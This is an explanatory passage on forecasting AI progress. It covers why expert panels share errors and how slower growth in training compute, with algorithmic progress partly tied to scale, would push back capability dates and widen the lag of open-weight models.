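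A panel averages out its members' independent mistakes, much as a trend averages out independent gains, but it doesn't correct the mistakes they share. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts who all remember the slower years before 2024 could easily make the same error.

The 2027 and 2050 dates need not conflict, because they describe very different achievements. A model could complete half of METR's month-long software tasks and still fall well short of a good lawyer or manager. Hong's results suggest that this gap is real. These methods help least with predicting how long it will take to close, because no existing trend measures progress across whole occupations.

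### If compute growth slows

Every extrapolation above assumes that training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, which can't continue forever. If compute grows fourfold a year while computing speed per dollar improves 1.3-fold, the cost of the largest training run roughly triples each year. The largest run would go from $1 billion to nearly $280 billion in five years. Investors might pay for several more such increases, but eventually spending has to grow more slowly.

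The simplest way to forecast a slowdown is to treat compute and algorithmic progress as separate. If compute grows fourfold a year and techniques improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If compute growth then drops to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and an advance that used to take one year takes 1.4 years.

That is too optimistic if some algorithmic progress comes from running the same techniques at larger scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's gain over the older LSTM grew as compute to the power 0.39. If compute grows fourfold a year, this effect alone would make techniques seem to improve 1.7-fold a year, and new inventions would have to supply only the remaining factor of about 1.75. If compute only doubles each year, the scale effect drops to 1.3-fold, which lowers total algorithmic progress from 3x to 2.3x a year. Effective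 compute then grows 4.6-fold a year, and an advance that would have taken one year takes 1.6. The exponent comes from very small models, and nobody has measured well how the gains from better data change with scale.

The invention of new techniques might also slow. With fewer new chips, researchers could run fewer large experiments, and small ones can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many techniques look good in small models but not in large ones. Other techniques would have looked useless if researchers had tried them too early. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of effort, but it became very valuable in larger models. If the yearly gain from new techniques, counted in doublings, fell in proportion to the growth of compute, the one-year advance would take two years.

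The usual reply is that researchers would change what they look for. Groups that can't count on a much larger training run next year have more reason to seek techniques that help at a fixed budget, such as better training data or practice problems for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has already worked under similar limits, and models generally improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

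To keep effective compute growing 12-fold a year, new inventions would have to improve efficiency 4.6-fold a year instead of 1.75-fold, which is almost three times as many doublings. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubts that large gains at a fixed budget are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already. Poorer groups have been looking for years, so we can't answer him by saying that nobody has tried. The case for large gains is stronger if AI agents take over much of the search. Ho still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency within a year once AI research is automated.

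A partial offset seems more likely than a full one. If so, a compute slowdown would delay the dates by more than the simplest calculation gives, but by less than if invention slowed just as much.

Slower growth in effective compute would also delay open-weight models in two ways. The frontier models they follow would arrive later, and open-weight models would take longer to close the same gap in compute. If effective compute grew 4.6-fold a year instead of 12-fold, a follower with 3.3 times less of it than the leader would be more than nine months behind instead of just under six.
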